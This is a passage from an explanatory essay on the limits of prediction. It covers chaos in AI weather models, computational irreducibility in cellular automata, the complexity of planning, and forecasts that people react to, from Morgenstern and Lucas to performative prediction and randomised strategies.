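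They also tried keeping only the changes to the starting state that improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well. These changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Even these may reflect faults that the two models share, since both learned from ERA5. When the researchers fitted a separate adjustment of the model for each day, the error fell by 87%, but they thought this was more likely overfitting. They now say the result makes them less sure that the 30-day fit is evidence of a longer limit.

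### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong model for testing Lorenz's argument, because AI weather models seem to lack the butterfly effect. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported this for Pangu-Weather in 2023. When they made tiny changes to the starting state of a physics-based model, its runs separated very quickly at first, and smaller changes grew faster. Pangu-Weather's runs separated at the same slow exponential rate however small the change was. In 2026 Selz and Craig found that AI models of very different designs also lacked the effect. A few had seemed to show it, but much of the rapid growth came from rounding errors in graphics chips.

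Vonich and Hakim think the lack of rapid small-scale error growth in AI models may not be a defect. They compared GraphCast's runs with real weather, and the model is still chaotic, with small errors doubling about once a day. AI models may leave out the rapid growth because it matters little to large weather systems.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the gap to coarse-graining in the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, and most AI models are trained on snapshots of it 6 or 24 hours apart. They tested this explanation on an artificial system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale weather. They trained networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect.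 Networks trained on all the detail had rapid error growth much like the true system's, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that coarse data allow a network to learn the average effect of small-scale weather without having to simulate it, so the network avoids the errors that a simulation would introduce.

Pangu-Weather allowed a check on real data, because its developers had trained separate versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The useful range was 9.3 days for the 24-hour version and 2.0 days for the one-hour version. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the one-hour version, almost as they do in a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this is the true butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, early error growth is fastest where rain is falling, but this was not always so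 in Pangu-Weather. The one-hour version could also produce unphysical weather near the poles.

The number of steps may be a simpler explanation for part of the lost range. Every step adds some error, and a ten-day forecast takes 240 one-hour steps but only ten 24-hour steps. Using a much simpler network, Kieu found that a single big step gave better forecasts than many small ones. The artificial system is better evidence for coarse-graining because the researchers could change the amount of small-scale detail while keeping the time step the same.

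Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather. One trained on ERA5 made useful predictions for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. Backward prediction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier weather, and running physics-based equations backwards soon produces values that grow without limit. The networks therefore seem to have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. If GraphCast has too, a month-long fit may be easier to achieve with it than with a physically faithful model, and may reveal less about the atmosphere.

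AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts might do better, since their developers train them to represent uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 five-day runs of each model from one date in June 2021. In all four, errors moved from smaller patterns to larger ones, as Lorenz's argument requires. The paper concludes that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but its evidence for this is thin. In three of the AI models, errors in patterns about 400 kilometres across started out about as large as they could get, so they had little room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, started with much smaller errors, and these failed to grow as expected.

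### Better data, better models or less detail

The weather is chaotic, and forecasts of its day-to-day course in the mid-latitudes now stay useful for about ten days. Researchers disagree about how many days better methods could add. If Lorenz was right about small-scale errors, nearly perfect data and models might extend the range to about 15 days. If Vonich and Hakim's first interpretation is right, large weather systems could be predictable for a month or more. A month's range would be very valuable to farmers and shipping companies, but even a superintelligence with that range could not predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

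It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain would come from better data and how much from better models. Zhang assumes a nearly perfect model and attributes the extra days to more precise starting data. Vonich and Hakim's experiments show that the two are hard to separate in practice. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a better model need not be more detailed, because leaving out small-scale weather can improve forecasts of the large systems.

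Some researchers apply the same idea to forecasts from two weeks to two months ahead. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that AI models do badly at this range largely because their training rewards fine details that nobody can predict. Their model predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It is about as skilful as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. The network in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather, makes a long-range forecast in one step instead of hundreds and also roughly matches ECMWF's system.

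Damping small-scale detail also seems to keep long simulations stable. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year each. Some produced runaway values, drifted away from realistic weather or stopped reproducing the seasons. When the researchers added small-scale noise, the stable models removed it, while the unstable ones amplified small-scale motion. The daily weather in a stable run is still not a forecast. Five or six weeks ahead, a good forecast might give the chance that a week will be warmer than usual, but not the day a storm will arrive.

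## What does computational irreducibility add?

A weather forecaster with perfect data would have no errors for chaos to magnify, but would still have to calculate what follows from the present state. If a process is computationally irreducible, nobody can shorten that calculation. The clearest examples are cellular automata, simple artificial systems whose rules and starting state anyone can know perfectly.

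### A rule worked by hand

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, at each step, according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule gives the next value for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

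Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the most famous of them, Rule 110, into two instructions. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1. A 1 becomes a 0 if the cells on both sides of it are 1s. Every other cell keeps its value. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
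| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 6 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

Between steps 2 and 3, for example, the middle 1 in the group of three has a 1 on each side, so it becomes a 0. The 0 just to the left of the group becomes a 1. Over hundreds of steps, the pattern mixes regular stripes with irregular patches. Nobody knows a quick way to find row one million from an arbitrary starting row.

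Other rules have shortcuts. If each cell simply copies its left-hand neighbour, row one million is the first row shifted a million places to the right. The shortcut for Rule 90 is harder to spot. Under this rule, a cell becomes a 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is a 1, and otherwise a 0. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) lists it among the rules that lead to random patterns. But after two steps, a cell is a 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away was a 1 at the start, because the cell's own old value counts twice and cancels out. The same is true of the cells four places away after four steps, and of those 1,048,576 places away after 1,048,576 steps. Anyone can therefore work out a cell's value more than a million steps ahead by looking at two cells. So a pattern that looks random may still have a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

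### Wolfram's conjecture

The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that there is no shortcut for predicting most complicated processes. Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that physicists had concentrated on exceptions such as the pendulum, for which a formula gives the position next Tuesday without tracing every swing until then. He reasoned that such a shortcut works only if the predictor can do more sophisticated computations than the system itself. But a computer is also a physical system, and many physical systems can act as computers. A predictor has no such advantage over them, so it has to follow their behaviour step by step.

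In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram extended this idea into the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost every process that is not obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication. If that is true, no future intelligence could predict further ahead than others by performing more sophisticated computations. Wolfram considers this a more fundamental problem for prediction than chaos, because it would remain even with complete information.

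Mathematicians have proved only a small part of this. Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can run any program a computer can run. Wolfram suspects that the same is true of most rules with complicated behaviour, and of much of nature. In 1985 he conceded that the known ways of building computers out of gases or chemical reactions were "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only in such constructions. He later acknowledged that some part of the principle could turn out to be false, and that even a proof that a wide range of systems are universal would not establish all of it.

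The argument also has a gap, because two machines that can run the same programs need not run them at the same speed. Given enough memory, a computer from 1980 can run any program that a new phone can, but more slowly. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram neither precisely defines "as many steps of computation" nor formally proves his claim.

### What mathematicians have proved

Several related results are rigorous, though each rules out less than Wolfram's principle would.

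One limit follows from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if it is "stops". Either answer would be wrong, so the method cannot exist. Cook shows how to turn any program into a starting row for Rule 110 so that the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the program stops. No single method can therefore tell, for every starting row, whether that sequence will ever appear. This rules out a universal method for questions with no time limit, but anyone can still check whether the sequence appears within a billion steps by running them.

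Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, found the same limit in a much more ordinary system, a single particle moving through a landscape of forces in three dimensions. Such a particle can imitate any computer program, so almost every question about its long-term motion has no general method of solution, even for someone who knows its starting position and speed exactly. But a program may need unlimited memory, and a single particle can hold that much information only in the endless decimal places of its position or speed. Heat would scramble the later digits in any real particle. Moore's result rules out a general method for predicting an idealised particle's ultimate fate, but planners rarely need such a method.

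A planner with a deadline cares more about how long it takes to forecast a fixed number of steps. To find one cell of Rule 110 after a million steps, a single processor has to make about a trillion updates, one for each earlier cell that could affect it. Enough processors working in parallel can do it in a million rounds, one per step. In *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, Moore and Nordahl asked whether any method could need far fewer rounds. They studied lattice gases, simple fluid models in which particles move on a grid and change direction when they collide.

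Moore and Nordahl showed how to build a computer out of these collisions. A particle moving upwards stands for "true", and its absence stands for "false". To check whether two statements are both true, they aim other particles so that each statement's particle, if present, produces one moving sideways. If both are present, the sideways particles collide and send a new particle upwards. With a similar arrangement for "not", they could make the gas evaluate any logic circuit. A fast way of predicting every lattice gas would therefore also be a fast way of evaluating every logic circuit.

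That makes the prediction problem P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe P-complete problems are inherently sequential, so extra processors do not speed them up much. Under a somewhat stronger assumption of the same kind, Moore and Nordahl calculate that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps, which is roughly a thousand rounds for a million steps. They conjecture that the true number grows in proportion to the number of steps, which would make simulation the best method.

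Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete. Cook's original construction was so inefficient that simulating a program seemed to take exponentially more steps of Rule 110 than the program itself took. A long run of Rule 110 might then have contained very little computation, leaving room for a large shortcut. Neary and Woods found a much more efficient construction.

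These results concern the worst case, such as a gas whose particles have been carefully arranged into logic gates, rather than the typical case. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a problem can be inherently sequential in general even if a fast parallel method solves most of the cases that occur in practice.

### Exact and approximate answers

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, argues that irreducibility rules out much less than its name suggests. He compares three ways a biologist could find the number of bacteria after 64 generations, starting from a single bacterium. Every bacterium splits in two each generation and none die.

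- Method A adds one for every existing bacterium in each generation. It needs 2⁶⁴ − 1 additions, or about 18 billion billion.
- Method B doubles the total in each generation, which takes 64 doublings.
- Method C calculates 2⁶⁴ directly by repeated squaring, which takes six multiplications and skips most of the generations.

One proposed definition calls a process irreducible if no formula gives the answer directly. By this definition, counting bacteria would be irreducible if Method C did not exist, even though Method B would still predict the result of Method A almost immediately.

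A stricter definition requires that no other method need fewer steps as the number of generations grows without limit. Tabatabaei Ghomi's counterexample is a wasteful version of Method B that does many extra operations in each generation. The work in both versions grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the definition treats them as equally fast. But Method B always finishes first, so it can predict the wasteful version's result. Even Method A is faster than the wasteful version until about the tenth generation. A limit that holds only in the long run may not affect a forecast for next year.

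Approximation weakens the limit further. Finding the best seating plan for a wedding, with friends together and enemies apart, is what computer scientists call an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the number of guests grows, but computer programs quickly find plans that are good enough. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only for someone who demands an answer in every case, infinitely far ahead or with perfect precision. No science meets those standards, so failing to meet them does not make something unpredictable in any useful sense.

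His argument shows that proving a process irreducible does not prove it unpredictable in practice, but not that a good approximation exists for any particular process. He also writes that irreducibility does not exclude a "pinball genius" who predicts the ball with striking accuracy. Chaos does exclude one, at least for a forecast made at launch that reaches beyond about a dozen bounces. Wolfram may be right that irreducibility is the deeper limit, since it would remain even with perfect data. But chaos is usually the more serious limit for a planner who has imperfect data and needs only a rough answer.

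### Predictable averages

Coarse-graining can remove irreducibility. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for cellular automata in 2006 by merging blocks of neighbouring cells into single cells. As Tabatabaei Ghomi describes their result, the merged pattern of an irreducible automaton may follow a much simpler rule. Rule 110, for instance, can turn into Rule 0.

That example also shows that a coarse forecast can be correct but useless. Under Rule 0, every cell becomes 0 after one step and stays 0, so the forecast is the same for every starting row. A useful coarse description has to be simple enough to predict and still contain what the forecaster wants to know.

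Heat meets both conditions. Moore and Nordahl pointed out that the equation for heat flow is easy to solve, even though it describes the average behaviour of a model of colliding balls that can simulate any computer. Predicting where each ball goes may require a full simulation, but an engineer who wants to know when a metal bar will be cool enough to touch can use the equation. Moore and Nordahl suspected that turbulent fluids have no such shortcut, but stressed that they had not proved it. The coarse weather models in the previous section suggest that some of the useful detail in a turbulent fluid can also remain after averaging.

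Wolfram accepts that many questions have easy answers. He allows for them at the end of his 1985 paper, and in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) he writes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility". A pocket is an aspect of the system that a forecaster can work out with limited effort. He thinks science consists largely of finding these pockets and that AI could help find more. The number of pockets matters less to a planner than whether they include what it needs to predict. Wolfram warns that people cannot always choose their questions to suit the available shortcuts.

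Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. He trained a network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the first part of a run, the network had to predict the rest. It predicted the simple regions correctly, but in the complicated ones it usually got the general look right and the details wrong. More training helped. Wolfram thought the results would probably not get much better, but he could not rule out further sudden improvements. The experiment is weak evidence for a limit, since a small network's failure to find a shortcut does not show that there is none.

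### More computing power

Even where no shortcut exists, a faster computer can simulate further ahead in the same time. If a simulation runs a thousand times faster than the process it describes, a year of the process takes less than nine hours to simulate. The question is how much further ahead each increase in computing power lets us simulate.

How much further ahead extra computing lets us predict a cellular automaton depends on its number of dimensions. Moore and Nordahl note that finding one cell after t steps takes about t² updates in a one-dimensional automaton, because the region that could have affected the cell grows in space as well as time. In three dimensions it takes about t⁴. With a thousand times more computing, we can therefore predict about 32 times further ahead in one dimension and 5.6 times further in three. By comparison, a thousandfold gain in precision adds only about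 four bounces to a pinball forecast. Irreducibility therefore limits a more capable predictor less than chaos does, because each improvement multiplies the range of the forecast instead of adding a fixed amount.

The kind of computing power also matters. If a problem is inherently sequential, a planner with enough processors gains little from adding more and instead needs processors that complete each step sooner. Liu and colleagues argue that progress in AI has relied mainly on doing more calculations in parallel, and that tasks such as physical simulation and long-range decision-making also need more sequential steps. The neural networks behind chatbots do a fixed number of sequential steps in each pass, however long the input is. They can do more by writing out their reasoning and reading it back, so the limit on each pass means that such tasks take more time, not that they are impossible.

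A simulation can run faster than a real system only if it leaves out most of the system's detail. A computer that tracked every molecule in a room would need far more matter than the room contains. Weather models omit nearly all of that detail and easily run faster than the weather, so irreducibility does not explain why their forecasts are limited to ten days. A planner would have much more trouble simulating a rival's decisions in advance if the rival had equally fast computers, because the rival could be running its own simulation.

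### Why hard games still have strong players

Planning involves choosing actions as well as predicting their results, and choosing can be harder than predicting. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this about chess generalised to boards of any size, with no limit on the length of a game: the time needed to decide whether a player can force a win grows exponentially with the size of the board. Unlike the results on lattice gases, their theorem does not depend on an unproved assumption.

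Missing information can make planning impossible to solve in general. Suppose the world has a finite number of possible states and each action moves it from one state to another with known probabilities, but the planner cannot see the current state. The planner wants to know whether any sequence of actions, however long, gives it more than a 50% chance of ending in a desired state. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) deals with an equivalent question about a simple type of machine, and as the title indicates, no method can answer it in every case. These sequences are open-loop plans, since the planner observes nothing along the way. If the plan has a maximum length, the planner can in principle check every sequence, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length.

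Planning against opponents is also difficult, because a standard approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding one is as hard as solving any problem in a class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Computers still play chess far better than people. The theorem on chess describes how the difficulty grows as the board gets larger, but real boards have 64 squares. A chess program also needs only to find better moves than its opponent, who faces the same hard problem. Liu and colleagues note that programs have reached superhuman strength in several board games by searching through possible continuations, and that in the game of Hex they keep improving as they search more positions. But Liu and colleagues also constructed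 artificial decision problems in which choosing even nearly optimal actions requires a long sequence of calculations.

Board games also suit search unusually well, because their rules specify exactly what each move will do. A planner that searches through political moves in the same way needs a model of how people will respond, and errors in that model can mislead the planner however many sequences of moves it examines.

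## Why are people who react to predictions hard to predict?

People often change their plans once they learn, or guess, what others expect of them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing by train from his enemy Moriarty. Holmes can stay on the train to Dover or get off at an earlier station, and Moriarty has to choose where to wait for him. If Holmes plans to go to Dover, Moriarty will expect this and wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can expect that too, so Holmes should go to Dover after all. Each further step of reasoning reverses the answer, so the problem would remain even if both men were cleverer.

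Morgenstern thought economic forecasters faced a similar difficulty. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any forecast published with enough authority changes what people do, which invalidates the forecast. He believed the problem affected predictions about society in general.

### Popper and future knowledge

Karl Popper thought he could prove that the course of history is unpredictable. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's 1957 summary of this argument and gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee what people would later learn about producing food.

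The second premise seems almost undeniable, because anyone who could state a discovery of 2050 today would already have made it. But Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because "future knowledge" is defined as what people will know later and do not know now. The definition does not show how much new knowledge there will be. People can also foresee a discovery in outline, as some did at the start of the twentieth century when they predicted television without knowing how to build one. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under specified conditions. His argument works best against detailed forecasts of a distant future in which new ideas matter a great deal.

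This argument also limits some forecasters more than others. Popper's formal version, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* discusses, concerns the future results of the predictor itself, human or machine. A teacher can predict much of what a class will learn next year because the teacher already knows it. Similarly, a planner that knew far more science than its rivals could predict many of their discoveries. It could not predict its own discoveries in detail, and those would matter more as it did more of the world's research.

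McDonough adds that Karl Marx's forecast of revolution helped prevent one, since capitalists could read his account of capitalism's faults and correct them. But two results from 1954 show that publishing a forecast need not make it fail.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and announce a price forecast that comes true once everyone has heard it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts.

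Suppose people are more likely to stay at home on election day if they expect many others to vote. If the forecast is a turnout of p, the actual turnout is 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% produces a turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 50% produces 55%. To find the number that fulfils itself, the forecaster sets the forecast equal to the result:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.533.

If the forecaster announces 53.3%, then 53.3% of people vote.

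If turnout changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will be correct even after people react to it. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must at some point equal the turnout it causes.

A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to find if the forecaster does not know how people react. One simple method is to announce the last election's turnout as the forecast for the next. Each forecast in the table is the turnout produced by the forecast above it. The right-hand column shows voters who react more strongly. Their turnout is 1.25 − 1.5p when the forecast is p, so the self-fulfilling forecast is 0.5.

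| Election | Weak reaction (0.8 − 0.5p) | Strong reaction (1.25 − 1.5p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.348 |

With weak reactions, the error halves each time and the forecasts settle at 0.533. With strong reactions, the error grows by half each time, so the forecasts swing away from 0.5 even though they started close to it. The forecaster could still find 0.5 by moving only halfway toward each new turnout. After forecasting 0.52 and seeing a turnout of 0.47, the forecaster would forecast 0.495. The next turnout would be 0.5075, and moving halfway again gives a forecast of 0.501.

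The method works only if people keep reacting in the same way. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how far the public will believe the forecast. If voters in the weak-reaction case reacted half as strongly as expected, announcing 53.3% would produce a turnout of 66.7%, and the correct forecast would have been 64%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

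Companies that use machine learning face the same problem when they retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have changed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They call a model performatively stable if it still fits best after people have reacted to it. Under certain technical assumptions, each retraining multiplies the distance from a stable model by at most

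εβ/γ.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the slope of the error curve, and γ measures how sharply that curve bends around its lowest point. If the ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges. In the turnout example, which uses squared errors, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is ε, which is 0.5 for the weak reaction and 1.5 for the strong one.

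When a small change in a forecast causes a sudden change in behaviour, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose published risk of failure is above 10%, and 30% of the banks it leaves alone fail. Any forecast above 10% is then too high, and any forecast of 10% or less is too low. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that choosing forecasts at random can solve this problem. The forecaster could announce 10% for a randomly chosen third of the banks and 10.1% for the rest. About 10% of all the banks would then fail, almost exactly as forecast. With Perdomo's method, a forecaster learns to make such forecasts by publishing predictions and observing the results, without knowing in advance how people will react. The method needs many similar cases, such as a lender's loans, so it would not suit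 a government facing a rare kind of crisis.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts of this kind can be correct on average and still useless. Suppose an authority gives every bank a 50% risk of failure, and panicking depositors then bring down half the banks at random. The forecast did not help anyone tell which banks would fail. If the authority had instead announced that every bank was safe, and depositors had stayed calm as a result, that forecast would have been right about every bank. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish between predicting well by learning what people already do and predicting well by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

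### Patterns that fail when someone uses them

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that governments could not rely on patterns in past data to choose new policies, because people adapt to the policies. His argument became known as the Lucas critique. The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

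with everything in percent. Unexpected inflation raises the prices that firms charge before wages catch up, so firms hire more people. While people expect inflation of 2%, years with 2% inflation have 5% unemployment and years with 4% inflation have 4%. A government might conclude that it can permanently reduce unemployment to 4% by accepting inflation of 4%. But people would come to expect the higher inflation and ask for higher wages. Unemployment would return to 5%, with inflation still at 4%.

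Lucas accepted that the models of his day could forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. The equation above still holds after the policy changes, so a government that understood how expectations form could have predicted the disappointment. The critique is therefore a reason to model how people think, which a more intelligent planner might do better.

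Goodhart's law describes a similar problem with measurements. When people are rewarded or penalised according to a measure, they change their behaviour to improve their score, and the measure becomes a less reliable sign of what it used to indicate. *Lucas Critique*, an online explainer, gives the example of employees who change how they work when managers introduce a new performance metric. A lender might find that people with several old bank accounts usually repay their loans. Once applicants learn this, those who are likely to default can keep old accounts open too. A measure that is harder to fake, such as a long record of repaid loans, would serve the lender better.

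Traders can remove a pattern from market prices by trading on it, even if no authority uses the pattern. If traders learn that a share priced at £100 will be worth £110 next month, they buy it until its price is close to £110. Anyone who buys after that gains almost nothing from the forecast. Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information. Prices in such a market change mostly because of news that traders did not expect.

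A trader with better information or a better model can still profit before others catch up. But the trader's own purchases push the price up, which limits what the trader can earn from each discovery. The argument also applies only to patterns that people can profit from by trading. For example, shops are busy in December even though everyone expects them to be.

### Randomising against an opponent

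Holmes can end the circle of guesses by choosing at random. The simplest case is a game called matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player chooses heads half the time, at random, and the second chooses heads with some probability q. The chance of a match is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½,

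whatever q is. Even a superintelligence that knew the first player's whole strategy would win only half the time, because it could not know how the next coin would fall. The same principle underlies the bluffing of poker programs.

The best probabilities depend on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose Holmes is certain to escape if he reaches Dover and Moriarty is not there. If Holmes gets off early and Moriarty is waiting at Dover, Moriarty can resume the chase, and Holmes has a 50% chance of escaping. If they choose the same station, Moriarty catches him. Holmes's best strategy is then to go to Dover with probability one third.

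- If Moriarty waits at Dover, Holmes escapes with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
- If Moriarty waits at the earlier station, Holmes escapes with probability 1/3.

Even with the best probabilities, Holmes has only a one-in-three chance of escaping, whatever Moriarty does. If he tossed a fair coin instead, Moriarty could wait at Dover and reduce that chance to a quarter. Holmes therefore has to know the stakes to choose the best probabilities.

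This protection also requires hiding the choice until the opponent has responded. A general can decide where to attack by tossing a coin, but a satellite may then show where the tanks are going. The choice must also be truly random, because a player who avoids long runs of heads gives the opponent a pattern to exploit.

A fixed list of moves is the hardest condition to meet outside a game. In matching pennies, a superintelligence can only choose heads or tails, but in a war or a commercial struggle it might develop a new weapon or win over an ally. In wars and trade disputes, both sides can also gain or lose together, and each is often unsure what the other wants. Randomising can therefore protect a weaker party's choice among options it already knows, such as which of two roads a convoy takes, but it does not protect that party from an opponent that can change what the options are worth.

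### Learning to predict a rival

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows why a player can fail to learn over time how an opponent thinks, even when both players reason perfectly. Its example is matching pennies with a different prize for each combination of coins: an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

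Suppose player A predicts that B will play tails, and A's best response is tails. If B is good at predicting A, B will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, so that the other has to predict only the probabilities. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options seem exactly equally good. If B thinks A will play heads with a probability of 0.127, B must value the four possible prizes in a way that makes heads and tails seem equally good at exactly that probability. If those values could fall anywhere in a range, the chance of this is zero, so at least one player predicts badly in every round.

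This simple version assumes that players think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead and learn by any rule that relies only on observed actions. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) states the conclusion cautiously: predictions differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time".

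The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational and predict each other only from observed actions. It does not cover a spy who reads B's plans, or a player who is willing to give up a tiny expected gain and so could randomise without an exact balance. It also does not show that a superintelligence would fail to predict a person with ordinary habits. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still find regular averages. If each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies approach those of the game's Nash equilibrium, even though neither player learns to predict the next move.

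Less rational players can also be hard to predict, because each keeps adapting to the other. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. After each step, a player gave every move a new score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

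The player then chose higher-scoring moves more often. The number α set how quickly the player forgot. At α = 1 only the latest step counted, and at α = 0 the player gave all past steps equal weight.

The players' strategies settled down when one player's gain was nearly the other's loss and both forgot quickly, but often kept changing chaotically when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. A player could choose a move almost every time for a while, then extremely rarely for a long time. The payoffs also had calm and turbulent periods, like the volatility clustering in share prices. Galla and Farmer suggest that markets may show this pattern simply because they are complicated games, though it can also arise without chaos.

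It remains uncertain how common such behaviour is outside simulations. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with experiments on real people and concluded that people may learn in or near the chaotic range, but most of the experiments used games with few moves. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) found that for games with many moves, the range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. By contrast, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that in games with many players and relatively few moves, a simple learning process almost always reaches an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. The two results cover different kinds of game and different ways of learning, so neither establishes how people behave in real markets or conflicts.

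Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable, because every learning method leads to chaos too complex to predict from past data. Their simulations do not test a much smarter player against an ordinary one. If Alice knew Bob's learning rule, the payoffs and his current scores, she could calculate his next strategy exactly. If she stopped adapting and played the same mixture of moves every time, Bob's strategy in their model would settle down, because he would have nothing new to react to.

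### When reactions make people more predictable

Alice's fixed strategy makes Bob predictable because he can rely on it. Conventions make millions of people predictable in the same way. Drivers in Britain keep left because each expects the others to. If they all read a forecast that traffic will keep left tomorrow, they have even more reason to keep left.

Palacio-Vera separates people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do from people who do the same. Drivers choosing a route belong to the first group, because a road that everyone expects to be empty fills up. Depositors in a bank run belong to the second, because each withdraws money if she expects the others to withdraw theirs. In Palacio-Vera's model, a forecast about people who copy one another comes true if everyone believes it. A public forecast can therefore be correct even if the forecaster could not have predicted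 what people would do without it. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe the forecast.

Laws make behaviour more predictable in a different way, by changing what people gain or lose. A planner who wants to know how fast people will drive on a new road can set a speed limit and enforce it. This makes very high speeds less common, though it doesn't help the planner predict where each driver is going. Enforcement has to be likely enough for drivers to take the limit seriously, and some will still look for stretches without cameras.

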